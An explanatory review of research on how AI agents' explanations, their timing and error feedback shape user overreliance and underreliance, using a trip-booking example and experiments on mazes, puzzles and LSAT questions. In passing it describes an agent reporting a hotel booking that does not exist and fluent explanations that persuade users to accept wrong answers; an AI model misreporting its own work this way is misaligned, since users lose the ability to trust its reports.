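# How the timing of AI agents' explanations and their feedback after errors affect how much users rely on them

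## What does it mean to rely on an AI agent the right amount?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps and takes actions for its user, such as searching, filling in forms, running code or paying for something, whereas an ordinary chatbot only answers. Both make mistakes, so users have to keep deciding when to accept the system's work and when to check it, correct it or throw it away. Researchers use the term "reliance" for what a user does at these moments, such as accepting, using or delegating. They began studying it decades before language models existed, first with autopilots and industrial controllers, then with software that recommends a diagnosis or a price, and now with chatbots and agents.

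When an agent explains itself and what the user learns after something goes wrong are two design choices that may change how people rely on it. Judging either choice requires a standard of good reliance. How often the user ends up with the right result is a bad standard, though it is the most obvious one.

### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an action

*Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review, still supplies the field's usual definition of trust. It treats trust as an attitude, the expectation that a machine or another person will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and that someone has something to lose. It treats reliance as behaviour, which trust influences but does not determine. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes more effort than the job itself. People may also rely on a system they doubt.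 A traveller with only ten minutes to spare may let a booking agent buy a ticket despite doubting it, and *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier findings that people accept AI advice despite reservations about the system.

Lee and See used the word calibration for the match between a person's trust and what the machine can do. Trust that exceeds the machine's abilities is overtrust, and trust that falls short of them is distrust. Calibrated reliance, which many papers call appropriate reliance, applies the same idea to behaviour and means relying on the AI when it is right and not when it is wrong. People made both kinds of mistake with older automation. Lee and See recount how the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty relied on a faulty navigation system for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground, and how operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much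 of the benefit.

Two rates measure these failures. Overreliance is the share of the AI's wrong outputs that the user accepts. Underreliance is the share of its right outputs that the user rejects. Most problems with average scores arise because these rates have different denominators.

### One hundred decisions

Suppose two people use an AI that is right in 80 of 100 cases. Assume that they always find the right answer themselves after rejecting a wrong output, and always reach a wrong answer after rejecting a right one.

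| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted, of 80 | 76 | 68 |
| Wrong outputs accepted, of 20 | 14 | 6 |
| Underreliance | 5% | 15% |
| Overreliance | 70% | 30% |
| Correct final results, of 100 | 82 | 82 |

Out of 100 results, User A correctly accepts 76 and correctly rejects 6, while User B correctly accepts 68 and correctly rejects 14. Both score 82%, two points better than someone who accepts everything, but A accepts 14 of the AI's errors, more than twice as many as the 6 that B accepts.

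Whether that matters depends on what each kind of error costs. If accepting a wrong output costs $300 (say, for a non-refundable ticket on the wrong day) and rejecting a right one costs $30, A loses $4,320 over the hundred decisions and B loses $2,160. If both errors cost the same, A and B lose the same amount, and if rejecting a right output costs more, A loses less. The 82% accuracy figure doesn't reflect these differences, or the extra work B does by rejecting 26 outputs to A's 10 and finding a replacement each time.

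Knowing how often a person follows an AI does little to show whether they rely on it the right amount. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) calculates the possible joint accuracy when an AI is right 66.7% of the time and a person follows it 66.7% of the time. Joint accuracy is 100% if the person rejects only wrong recommendations and 33.3% if they reject only right ones.

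Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, provides the missing measure of whether a person can tell good outputs from bad ones. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies it to AI advice, using a model with two parameters. The first, d′, is the ability to discriminate between correct and incorrect advice, and it is zero for a person who accepts both at the same rate. The second is a general readiness or reluctance to take advice. In its simplest form, d′ is z(share of right outputs accepted) minus z(share of wrong outputs accepted), where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. User A has a d′ of about 1.1 and user B about 1.6, so B is better at telling the outputs apart, as well as less ready to accept them.

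Average accuracy was misleading in this way in a real experiment. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) had 240 people judge used-car prices with help from an AI that was right 75% of the time. One group saw only the AI's overall verdict. Another also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, with explanations. The second group made more correct decisions (66.9%, against 61.8% in the first) but also overrelied more, accepting 64.6% of the wrong advice, against 56.2%. Its whole gain in accuracy came from accepting more of the right advice. Calculated from these group averages, d′ was only slightly higher in the second group, at about 0.4 against about 0.3.

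The evidence that overreliance rose is weaker than the evidence that acceptance rose. When Mishra and colleagues compared all four groups, they found no reliable difference on the cars where the AI was wrong. They did find one (p = .040) when they compared everyone who saw the separate verdicts with everyone who did not. In either case, the higher average score does not show that people caught more mistakes, because someone who accepted every verdict without reading it would have scored 75%, well above both groups.

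Definitions of relying too much and too little can conflict when people working with an AI score below what the AI would reach alone. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, observe that if these people still do better than people without the AI, they seem to rely on it too little. But most of the loss often comes from accepting bad advice, which the usual definition counts as relying too much. In the car-price experiment, both the scores and the errors point to relying too little, since people rejected right advice in 20.8% of all decisions and accepted wrong advice in about 15%.

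Guo and colleagues resolve the contradiction by defining reliance as the probability that a person goes with the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own. They compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information, and split the gap between their scores into the loss from following the AI too often or too seldom overall and the loss from following it on the wrong occasions. A person who can't tell good outputs from bad, and who does worse than the AI when working alone, does best to accept everything, even though this means an overreliance of 100%. The share of accepted errors is therefore a poor test of whether someone is being reasonable, but it is still the right measure of whether a design helps people catch mistakes, as long as the share of rejected right outputs is reported with it.

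### How researchers measure reliance

The simplest measure is how many of an AI's wrong outputs people accept. But a person may have reached the same wrong answer alone, in which case the AI changed nothing. Most experimenters therefore ask people for their own answer first, then show them the AI's and let them revise. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experimental papers, 20 of which used this procedure. It lets experimenters measure switching, the share of cases in which a person drops their own answer for the AI's. However, committing to an answer first is also known to make people think more before they accept the AI's, so these experiments may understate how readily people go along with an AI in ordinary use.

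Papers use different denominators, so their percentages can't be compared directly. For example, *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) counts a wrong output as overreliance only if it contradicted the user's first answer and the user then adopted it. The calculation leaves out anyone who was wrong from the start and stayed wrong. Raees and Papangelis found little agreement on how to measure reliance. Of the 22 papers they examined, 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 reported overreliance and 8 reported underreliance.

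Other measures of reliance look at how much people would pay for a tool or whether they hand work over to it. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, asked 577 people how much they would pay to use an AI that draws diagrams, when a correct diagram would earn them $0.50. A random draw then set the price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the drawn price rather than their bid, so they had no reason to bid low. People who had watched the tool fail once in ten demonstrations bid $0.27 on average, compared with $0.24 after three failures and $0.21 after five. These bids measure how much people want the tool before they see its work, but not whether they would spot a particular error in that work.

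Delegation is closer to what users of agents do. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people decided, in each of 30 trials, whether to use an AI's answer. The tasks included travel planning.

All these measures suit tasks with one output and one decision. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that reliance on language models often involves no single decision. A user may keep half a draft, accept an argument but reject its conclusion, or adopt the system's framing early on without noticing. The researchers suggest comparing a user's draft with the final text, or tracking what the user adopts at each turn. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) sorted users' replies to chatbots in real conversations. In 28.7% of 368,644 replies to a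 checkable claim or recommendation, the user asked for support for the answer or disputed it. In the rest, the user carried on without doing either. Some of these users may have checked elsewhere, and the transcripts cannot show whether the answers were right.

Trust questionnaires are easier to run than these methods, but they provide weaker evidence. People usually rate the system as a whole, whereas overreliance concerns particular wrong outputs, and Raees and Papangelis note that people can rate a system highly simply because it agrees with them. Trust is also only weakly related to behaviour. In a fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026) reports a correlation of .425 between trust in the AI and following its advice, so trust accounted for about 18% of the variation. The reported correlations within the separate groups were negative, so even the direction of the relationship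 is somewhat uncertain.

Self-reports can also be insensitive. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju examined people's estimates of the AI's future accuracy after each trial, when they had just learned whether it was right. The estimates did not change 67.3% of the time. The users might have learned nothing, or they might have just rounded their estimates.

Trust still matters. In Srinivasan and Thomason's study, doctors accepted 26% of the AI's misdiagnoses when they reported high trust and 8% when they reported less. When they reported low trust, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. Trust ratings can help explain why people rely on an AI as they do, but judging whether they rely on it the right amount requires looking at their behavior.

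### Where the choices arise: booking a trip

Suppose a user asks an agent to arrange a trip to Lisbon for a two-day meeting. The user wants to arrive the evening before, stay within walking distance of the meeting, and spend no more than $900. The agent searches for flights, picks one, reserves a hotel, pays and sends a confirmation. Its explanations can vary in who initiates them and when they come. An unprompted explanation, which many papers call proactive, comes without the user asking, while an explanation on request comes only when the user asks for it. Either kind can come at any of several points in the task.

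| | Before the agent acts | While it acts | After it has acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprompted | It presents a plan with direct flights only, and gives the reason | It reports a switch to a non-refundable fare because the flexible one breaks the budget | The confirmation includes the reasons for the flight and the hotel |
| On request | The user asks why the plan leaves out a cheaper airline | The user opens a panel to see why it dropped a hotel | The user asks why the return flight leaves at six in the morning |

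The two choices raise different problems, but designers can easily confuse them because in practice a plan shown before the action tends to be unprompted, and users tend to ask questions afterwards. An explanation on request does not bother users who do not want it, but it depends on the user suspecting something, and a user who has not noticed that the return flight is on the wrong day has no reason to ask. An explanation before payment can still prevent a bad purchase, while a later one can at best prompt a repair, though the user can then check it against the finished booking.

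The trip also fits poorly with the assumption behind the hundred decisions, that rejecting a wrong output produces a right one. A traveller who rejects a bad itinerary still has no itinerary, and may lose the fare if they have already paid. A single "yes" at the end accepts the flight, the fare conditions, the hotel and the dates, though some are harder to check than others. Reading the date on a ticket takes seconds, but checking whether there was a better flight means repeating much of the search. The time and effort a check takes is its verification cost.

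A user can learn about an error in two ways. Outcome feedback is information from outside the AI about whether its work was right, such as an airline email showing the wrong date or a colleague pointing out that the hotel is across the river. In experiments, it is usually the correct answer, shown after each case. An error report is a message from the AI itself that something went wrong, for example that the payment failed or that it booked Tuesday instead of Wednesday.

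An error report can arrive immediately, but only if the agent detects its mistake and discloses it. Outcome feedback does not depend on the agent, but it may come late. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) warn in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that in many domains it may not come at all. The two can also conflict, as when an agent reports that it has booked a hotel room but the hotel has no record of the reservation. A traveller who relies on the report will discover the error only at check-in.

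## When does an explanation help people catch an AI's mistakes?

The timing of an explanation matters only if the explanation can help, and explanations often don't help people catch errors. A wrong suggestion by itself draws people away from right answers. In *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), 108 people answered questions about meal planning with diabetes, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, people abandoned 94 of the 203 right answers they had started with. A useful explanation would prevent some of these switches without making people distrust good advice.

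### Two accounts of what explanations do

An explanation can help people catch a mistake if the wrong answer comes with a bad reason and they notice it. In most of the early experiments users didn't notice, and explanations either left overreliance unchanged or increased it. Perhaps people treat the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), argue that people seldom think through each suggestion and its explanation, and instead form general habits about when to follow the AI. If so, better explanations would mostly make people accept more suggestions, whether right or wrong, and designers would do better to make users think before they can accept one, an approach called cognitive forcing.

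Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, instead attribute overreliance to the effort of checking the AI's answer. They argue that people weigh this effort, often unconsciously, against what they stand to gain. In many of the earlier experiments, explanations didn't save people work because checking them took about as much effort as doing the task. For a reading comprehension question, for example, following the AI's argument took roughly as much effort as reading the passage.

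Vasconcelos and colleagues make this argument in words, but it amounts to a simple rule. A person should check an output when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the output is wrong, d is the chance that checking will reveal the error, L is the loss from accepting the wrong output, and c is the verification cost.

In the Lisbon example, the agent has picked a flight and is waiting for the traveller's approval. The traveller could check whether the date is right, or whether the agent missed a better flight, or both. Suppose they value their time at $30 an hour, or 50 cents a minute. The figures below are invented.

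| What the traveller checks | p | d | L | p × d × L | c | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The date on the ticket | 2% | 95% | $300 | $5.70 | $0.10 | Yes |
| Whether there was a better flight, with no explanation | 30% | 50% | $40 | $6.00 | $10.00 | No |
| The same, with a list of the flights the agent rejected | 30% | 50% | $40 | $6.00 | $2.00 | Yes |
| The same, with a note of what the agent left out of its search | 30% | 90% | $40 | $10.80 | $10.00 | Yes, barely |

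Without an explanation, a traveller would need 20 minutes to look for a better flight, which isn't worth it even though the agent is wrong nearly a third of the time. A list of rejected flights with their prices and times lets the traveller check the agent's choice in four minutes. A note that the agent searched only one of two nearby airports makes the 20-minute search more likely to catch a mistake, because the traveller knows where to look.

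This rule also covers the idea that people take explanations as a sign of competence. The traveller decides whether to check based on their own estimate of p, and a confident paragraph about why this flight is the best choice may lower that estimate without changing the real chance of an error. If the estimate falls from 30% to 5%, the expected gain from checking drops to $1, and the traveller no longer reads even the four-minute list. So the same explanation can make checking easier and make people less inclined to do it. Experiments are needed to find out which effect is larger.

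Checking also becomes less worthwhile as agents improve. If an agent misses a better flight only 3% of the time, the expected gain from checking is 60 cents, and any check longer than 72 seconds costs more than it saves. A traveller who then stops checking is reasonable, but will accept nearly all the remaining errors. The rule makes the simplifying assumptions that finding an error avoids the whole loss and that checking never leads anyone to reject a good flight.

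### Mazes, where a wrong answer has a visible flaw

In work first posted in 2022, Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route. When the suggested exit was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who followed it closely would find the mistake.

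In the largest mazes (50 by 50), people who saw the route highlighted accepted fewer wrong exits than people who saw only the suggested exit. In the smallest (10 by 10), highlighting made no difference. This is what one would expect if highlighting helps by reducing the work of checking, since solving a small maze is hardly more work than checking a route through it. The researchers also expected highlighting to help in medium-sized mazes, but they found no benefit there.

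Their second study gave people the same information in a form that was harder to use. Instead of seeing the route highlighted, they read it as a string of directions ("left, up, right") beside the maze. They accepted more wrong exits than people with the highlighted route, in both medium and large mazes. They did no better or worse than people with no explanation. That counts against the idea that any explanation works as a sign of competence, since the written directions should then have increased overreliance. This evidence is limited because the comparison with no explanation was exploratory, the researchers had deliberately removed features known to build trust, and a list of turns is much less persuasive than a language model's fluent prose.

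A third, smaller study made the errors more obvious. Sixteen people saw a route that stopped where it hit a wall, and 15 others saw one that turned blue from that point on. The partial route led to less overreliance than the bare suggestion or the written directions, but did no better than the full highlighted route. With the blue route, nobody accepted a wrong exit. People evidently don't accept an AI's answer when they can see at a glance that it is wrong, although 15 people are too few to estimate the rate of overreliance precisely.

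The other two studies concerned the benefits of checking. In one, 114 people earned either $0.01 or $0.50 for each maze they solved. They accepted fewer wrong exits when the pay was higher, as the rule predicts when L rises. In the other, 76 people made choices that revealed how much money an explanation was worth to them. They valued explanations more when the maze was harder and when the explanation was easier to follow.

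Mazes make it unusually easy to catch an AI's mistakes from its explanation. A route to the wrong exit has to cross a wall somewhere, so d is close to 1 for anyone who looks carefully. But a language model can defend a wrong answer with a paragraph in which every sentence is plausible, and the user may read all of it without noticing anything wrong.

### Explanations written by language models

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Persuasion Paradox*, tested such paragraphs on two kinds of task. The first was a set of visual puzzles in which people pick the missing figure in a three-by-three grid from eight options. The researchers split 100 university students into five groups of 20. One group had no AI. Another saw only the AI's answer. The other three saw the answer with either a language model's explanation, a heatmap of the parts of the image that mattered most to the AI, or the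 probability the AI gave to each option. Everyone worked on ten puzzles, and the AI was right on six of them.

Cohen and colleagues measured recovery, the share of the AI's wrong answers that people replaced with the right one. The group that saw explanations recovered 13 of 80 wrong answers (16.2%), while the group that saw probabilities recovered 30 of 80 (37.5%). The explanation group accepted more of the AI's right answers (84.2% against 75.8%), which made up for part of the difference, but its overall score was still lower, at 57.0% against 60.5%.

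These figures are not strong evidence against explanations, because the difference in recovery was not statistically significant (p = .055). Cohen and colleagues have since revised the paper's title and claims accordingly. The original abstract reported significantly better recovery with probabilities, based on a test across all the conditions at once, which can't show which of them differ. To count as having recovered, people also had to find the right answer after rejecting the AI's wrong one, and students without an AI solved only 24.6% of the puzzles. Some people may well have noticed errors that they couldn't fix.

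The second task showed the opposite pattern. Another 80 students, in four groups of 20, answered logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was again right on six of the ten questions.

| What students saw with the AI's answer (LSAT) | Right answers accepted | Recovery from wrong answers | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
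| Language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Here, when the language model gave explanations, students accepted more of its right answers and recovered from more of its wrong ones. If the explanations had only made the AI seem competent, students should have recovered from fewer wrong answers. The students also scored well above the AI's own 60%, which the groups in the visual task had at best matched.

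Cohen and colleagues offer several possible reasons for the reversal. An LSAT explanation uses the same kind of language as the question, so a student can compare the two directly, whereas an explanation of a visual puzzle has to be translated back into shapes and positions. The two tasks therefore differ in c. A stated probability gives people information about p, which can help them decide which answers to check but doesn't help them do the checking. In the visual task, the AI often spread its probabilities over several options, which was a useful warning. On the LSAT questions, it often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer, so anyone who used the number to decide what to check would have skipped those questions. The two experiments also used different models and different explanations, so we can't tell from them which of these reasons matters most.

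A smaller study by the same researchers provides some evidence for the persuasive effect. In it, 27 master's students solved visual puzzles in stages, first alone, then with the AI's answer, then with an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the answer and stayed about the same, at 48.8%, after the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer, but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale after the explanation.

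### Explanations, sources and contradictions

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment that separated the effects of explanations from those of sources. Its 308 participants each answered eight questions, all with two possible answers, with help from a fictional language model called Theta. The researchers had prepared Theta's answers in advance and made half of them wrong. Each answer appeared alone, with an explanation, with links to sources, or with both. In the table, d′ measures how well people tell right outputs from wrong ones and is calculated from the group averages.

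| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 |

Some of the d′ values are negative because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong on their own, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible than the right ones. Explanations mainly made people accept more answers, whether right or wrong. Sources made people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, but this benefit was smaller when the answer also included an explanation.

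People's ratings help explain why. On a seven-point scale of how well Theta justified its answer, explanations of right answers scored 5.52 and explanations of wrong answers 5.51. Readers couldn't tell them apart, so reading the explanation barely raised d for these questions. But explanations did reassure readers, since the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question about a wrong answer fell from 65.3% without an explanation to 27.6% with one. This reassurance could be a particular problem for designs that explain only on request.

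Three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. For example, Theta wrongly answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave the populations of Brazil and South America as about 213 million and 430 million, which makes the share about half. People accepted 69.7% of the answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. Kim and colleagues found these contradictions in the generated text rather than adding them at random, so the difference may partly reflect the three questions involved. In the maze study, nobody accepted an answer that its own explanation disproved, perhaps because the blue line marked the error, while here readers had to notice that the two numbers mattered and then compare them.

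Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. When people did click, they got the right answer in 37.0% of the cases where Theta was wrong, compared with 24.2% when they had links but didn't click. The links may not explain all of that difference, because people who click may be more careful anyway. People spent about a minute longer on a question when they clicked, and they received $3.75 however well they did. The rule would predict few clicks when people have so little to lose from a wrong answer, and a traveller about to spend $900 might behave differently. But the links also raised confidence in wrong answers, from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7, and some participants wrote that an answer seemed more credible simply because it had sources. The experiment therefore supports both accounts.

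### What makes an explanation worth reading

To reveal an error, an explanation needs to refer to something the reader can check. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, looked for such features in explanations given during trivia tournaments, where 23 experienced players in nine teams competed alongside 16 AI agents. On some questions, a team first agreed on its own answer, then saw answers from two agents, each with an explanation and a confidence score, before deciding what to submit. One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One agent reasoned correctly but got the arithmetic wrong and answered carbon with 93% confidence. The other answered nitrogen with 87% confidence. The team, which had already said nitrogen, kept its answer. Anyone who knows the atomic numbers can check this arithmetic in seconds, regardless of the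 confidence scores.

Teams abandoned their own wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues from the question. This finding is mainly about accepting good advice and less about catching an agent's errors. When teams started with a right answer, they switched to an agent's wrong one only 1.7% of the time. The 12% difference is also correlational, and the agents that cited clues may have been better or faced easier questions.

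Gor and colleagues then examined which features of an explanation predicted that its answer was correct, and which predicted that people would choose it. The best predictors of correctness were whether the explanation showed an understanding of the question and whether its reasoning was coherent, as rated by a language model. More superficial features, such as quotation marks and wording that resembled the question, predicted people's choices. The only feature among the strongest predictors of both was whether the explanation was based on evidence from the question. Basing explanations on evidence is therefore a sensible aim, but an agent could also persuade people by quoting passages that don't support its answer, so quotations help people catch errors only if they check that the passages support the answer.

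Another way to raise d is to present the case against the answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested this in one of two studies with evaluators who knew that the AI was usually but not always right. Seeing arguments for both possible answers made the evaluators more accurate when the AI was wrong, but the researchers found no overall advantage for any method they tested. When an AI is usually right, even a clear gain on its wrong answers can add little to overall accuracy, and that gain is easily lost if the counterarguments also lead people to reject correct answers.

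### When help makes people's errors more like the AI's

Showing people alternative answers does not reliably help them catch an AI's errors. In *Toward Human AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), researchers showed people an AI's top two answers when its confidence was low. Accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's own 37.7%. Most of the gain came from people adopting correct suggestions, and little came from overriding wrong ones.

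A larger study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026), found that people with AI help corrected fewer of the AI's errors than people without it. The study collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, many of them about whether an AI had behaved safely or honestly. Some people worked without help. Others saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Sonnet model, in random order and each with a short rationale. In another condition, Google's Gemini split each question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about, and people edited those and supplied the rest. The researchers took the most common answer among three people as the group's answer.

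| | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| All questions, candidate answers | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| All questions, smaller questions | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Questions Sonnet got wrong, candidate answers | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Questions Gemini got wrong, smaller questions | 36.2% | 21.8% |

With either kind of help, people's overall accuracy hardly changed, but their accuracy on the questions the model got wrong fell by more than 14 points. On the questions the model got right, their accuracy rose by 7.3 points with candidate answers and by 11.5 with smaller questions. The same happened with plans for agents' actions. People correctly judged 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans without help, 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with smaller questions, while they got better at judging the safe ones with help.

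Neither kind of help seems to have made errors much easier to find. When Sonnet's top-ranked answer was wrong but the right one was also on the list, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on questions about detecting lies by language models, and 16% of the time on a set about emotional intelligence. They weren't deferring to the model's ranking, because they couldn't see it. The rationales for each candidate apparently did little to help them tell the right answer from the wrong ones. With the smaller questions, Gemini was supposed to hand over the parts where its confidence was low, but on one dataset about cultural knowledge it filled in 96% of the answers itself, so people mostly reviewed its work.

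Shi and colleagues describe these comparisons as observational, so the comparisons don't establish that the help caused the decline. The people without help also saw no AI answers, so the figures can't separate the effect of seeing an AI's reasons from the effect of seeing its answers. The experiments by Kim and colleagues and by Cohen and colleagues are better evidence on whether the reasons made things worse than the answers alone would have. Their results differ depending on whether readers could check the explanation against something.

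As a next step, Shi and colleagues suggest giving people evidence without the AI's conclusion. They cite an earlier experiment in which people relied on an AI more appropriately when they saw search results and evidence but not its verdict. An agent asking a traveller to approve a flight has to show which flight it picked, but it can also show the fares and times it compared, so that the traveller can look for a better flight without first being persuaded by the agent's reasons.

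## Should an assistant explain without being asked or wait for a request?

An unprompted explanation reaches users who don't suspect a problem and so wouldn't ask for help. Even people who could use help often don't ask for it. *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (Liu, Karoui and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research on web surveys in which often fewer than 10% of respondents used optional clarifications. Many had already misread the question by the time the system reacted.

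But an unprompted explanation takes time to read and interrupts everyone who receives it, including people who had no use for it. It can also persuade people of something false, as some explanations did in the experiment by Kim and colleagues.

Explaining on request avoids these drawbacks and lets people decide what to find out. But an agent that also volunteers explanations can end up with fewer requests. Explanations made participants in Kim and colleagues' study less inclined to ask follow-up questions, so a reassuring explanation may discourage a question that would have exposed the agent's mistake.

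### An expected-value rule for speaking up

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz proposed that a system calculate whether to act without being asked. "Mixed initiative" means that either the user or the system can start something. His test case, LookOut, analysed each email a user opened in Microsoft Outlook and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule an appointment. Depending on the estimate, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in the details.

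The program should act when the expected value of acting is higher than the expected value of doing nothing. If q is the probability that the user wants the service, this means acting when

q × B > (1 − q) × C

where B is what a user who wants the service gains if the program acts, and C is what a user who doesn't want it loses. The threshold for acting is q = C / (B + C).

The rule becomes simpler for explanations if reading one costs everybody about the same. Call that cost k, and let b be the benefit to someone who needs the explanation. The agent should then explain without being asked when

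q × b > k

Suppose the agent has switched the Lisbon traveller to a non-refundable fare because the flexible one exceeds the budget. Some travellers need to know this because their meeting might move. Assume the explanation is worth $20 to them on average, and that stopping to read it costs any traveller $2, or four minutes at the earlier rate of 50 cents a minute. The agent should volunteer the explanation if q is above 10%. If the message would interrupt a presentation, raising the cost to $8, the threshold would be 40%.

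Waiting for a request costs nothing until someone makes one, but its value depends on how many of the people who need the explanation ask for it. The table compares the options using these invented figures. The last column is Horvitz's option of asking the user first. In this example, the one-line question costs every user another 50 cents, and half of the people who need the explanation say yes.

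| Chance that the traveller needs the explanation | Explain unprompted | Wait, and everyone who needs it asks | Wait, and one in ten of them ask | Ask first, and half of them accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | −$1.60 | $0.36 | $0.04 | −$0.32 |
| 10% | $0.00 | $1.80 | $0.18 | $0.40 |
| 50% | $8.00 | $9.00 | $0.90 | $4.00 |

If everyone who needed the explanation asked for it, waiting would always be best, because nobody else would have to read it. If only one in ten of those people ask, the agent should wait when there is a 2% chance that the user needs the explanation, ask whether they want it when the chance is 10%, and explain without being asked when it is 50%. The choice between the two designs depends largely on how often people recognise that they need an explanation.

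The threshold also depends on the situation. Horvitz points out that it should rise when users are deep in another task and fall when they are in a hurry, because a rushed user loses more if the help doesn't come. Users took longer to be ready for scheduling help when an email was long, so LookOut waited longer before offering it. Users could also set the thresholds themselves.

LookOut could check its estimate by recording whether the user went on to open the calendar. An explaining agent lacks this feedback, because when a traveller approves a booking without reading the explanation, the approval doesn't show whether they needed it. The agent can't rely on spotting its own errors either. Some systems can estimate when they are likely to fail, such as robots that warn people in advance, but an agent that detected a wrong date could simply correct the booking. And b can be negative if the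 explanation leads someone to accept a mistake. To use the rule, an agent needs some other sign that a user would benefit from an explanation, and the most obvious one is a request.

### Making people ask, wait or answer first

Buçinca and colleagues tested three designs that make people do something before they get the AI's help, one of which was a button for requesting it. They analysed data from 199 people recruited online. For each pictured meal, participants had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour, picking both from lists of about ten. A simulated AI identified the main source of carbohydrates in 75% of the pictures. In the rest, it suggested replacing an ingredient that was low in carbohydrates.

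The AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and its four best replacements, with the carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity of each. A careful reader could therefore notice that the bread, say, was missing from the list. Two of the designs showed all this immediately, one of them with a confidence figure when the AI was uncertain. The other three used cognitive forcing:

- On demand: people saw the suggestion and the explanation only if they clicked a button.
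- Update: people chose an answer without the AI, then saw its suggestion and explanation and could change their minds.
- Wait: people saw a message for 30 seconds that the AI was processing the image, and then the suggestion and explanation.

Another version had no AI. Each participant worked with two designs, and in each the AI was wrong on three of the twelve questions that counted. The table shows how well participants identified the main source of carbohydrates.

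| | Immediate explanation | Cognitive forcing | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: accepted its ingredient | 64% | 48% | – |
| AI wrong: chose the right ingredient | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| All questions: chose the right ingredient | 56% | 57% | 42% |

Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance (p = .003), but it recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong advice, compared with people with no AI, who got 49% of the same questions right. It also made no difference to overall performance, which implies that people did a little worse when the AI was right. Based on these averages, they chose the right ingredient in roughly 67% of those cases with cognitive forcing and 72% with immediate explanations.

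The effect was weaker on the full task, which also required choosing the best replacement. When the AI was wrong, correct choices rose from 3% to 9%, and the drop in overreliance from 30% to 26% wasn't significant.

The experiment doesn't show that explanations should wait for a request, because the on-demand button hid the AI's suggestion as well as its explanation. People who clicked it were asking for advice, and until then they had to look at the meal without the AI's influence, much as people did in the update design. An AI travel agent that shows its chosen flight and hides only the reasons doesn't give the traveller that chance to think first. We also can't credit the button in particular, because the three forcing designs didn't differ significantly from one another and the main comparison pools them.

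People rated the forcing designs as more complex than the immediate explanations. People who trusted the AI more, or were more eager to use it often, tended to do worse when it was wrong. A company that chooses a design based on satisfaction ratings could easily choose the one that leads users to miss more of the AI's errors.

Buçinca and colleagues also split participants at the median by need for cognition, a measure of how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. In the higher half, overreliance fell from 77% with immediate explanations to 57% with cognitive forcing. In the lower half, it fell from 50% to 37%, a non-significant drop. With immediate explanations, the lower half overrelied less than the higher half but was no better at catching errors. They more often picked a wrong ingredient that the AI hadn't suggested (38% against 16%), which doesn't count as overreliance.

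The researchers conclude that cognitive forcing mostly helps people who already like thinking hard. That may be true, but a significant drop in one half of the participants and a non-significant drop in the other don't show that the two drops differ.

 

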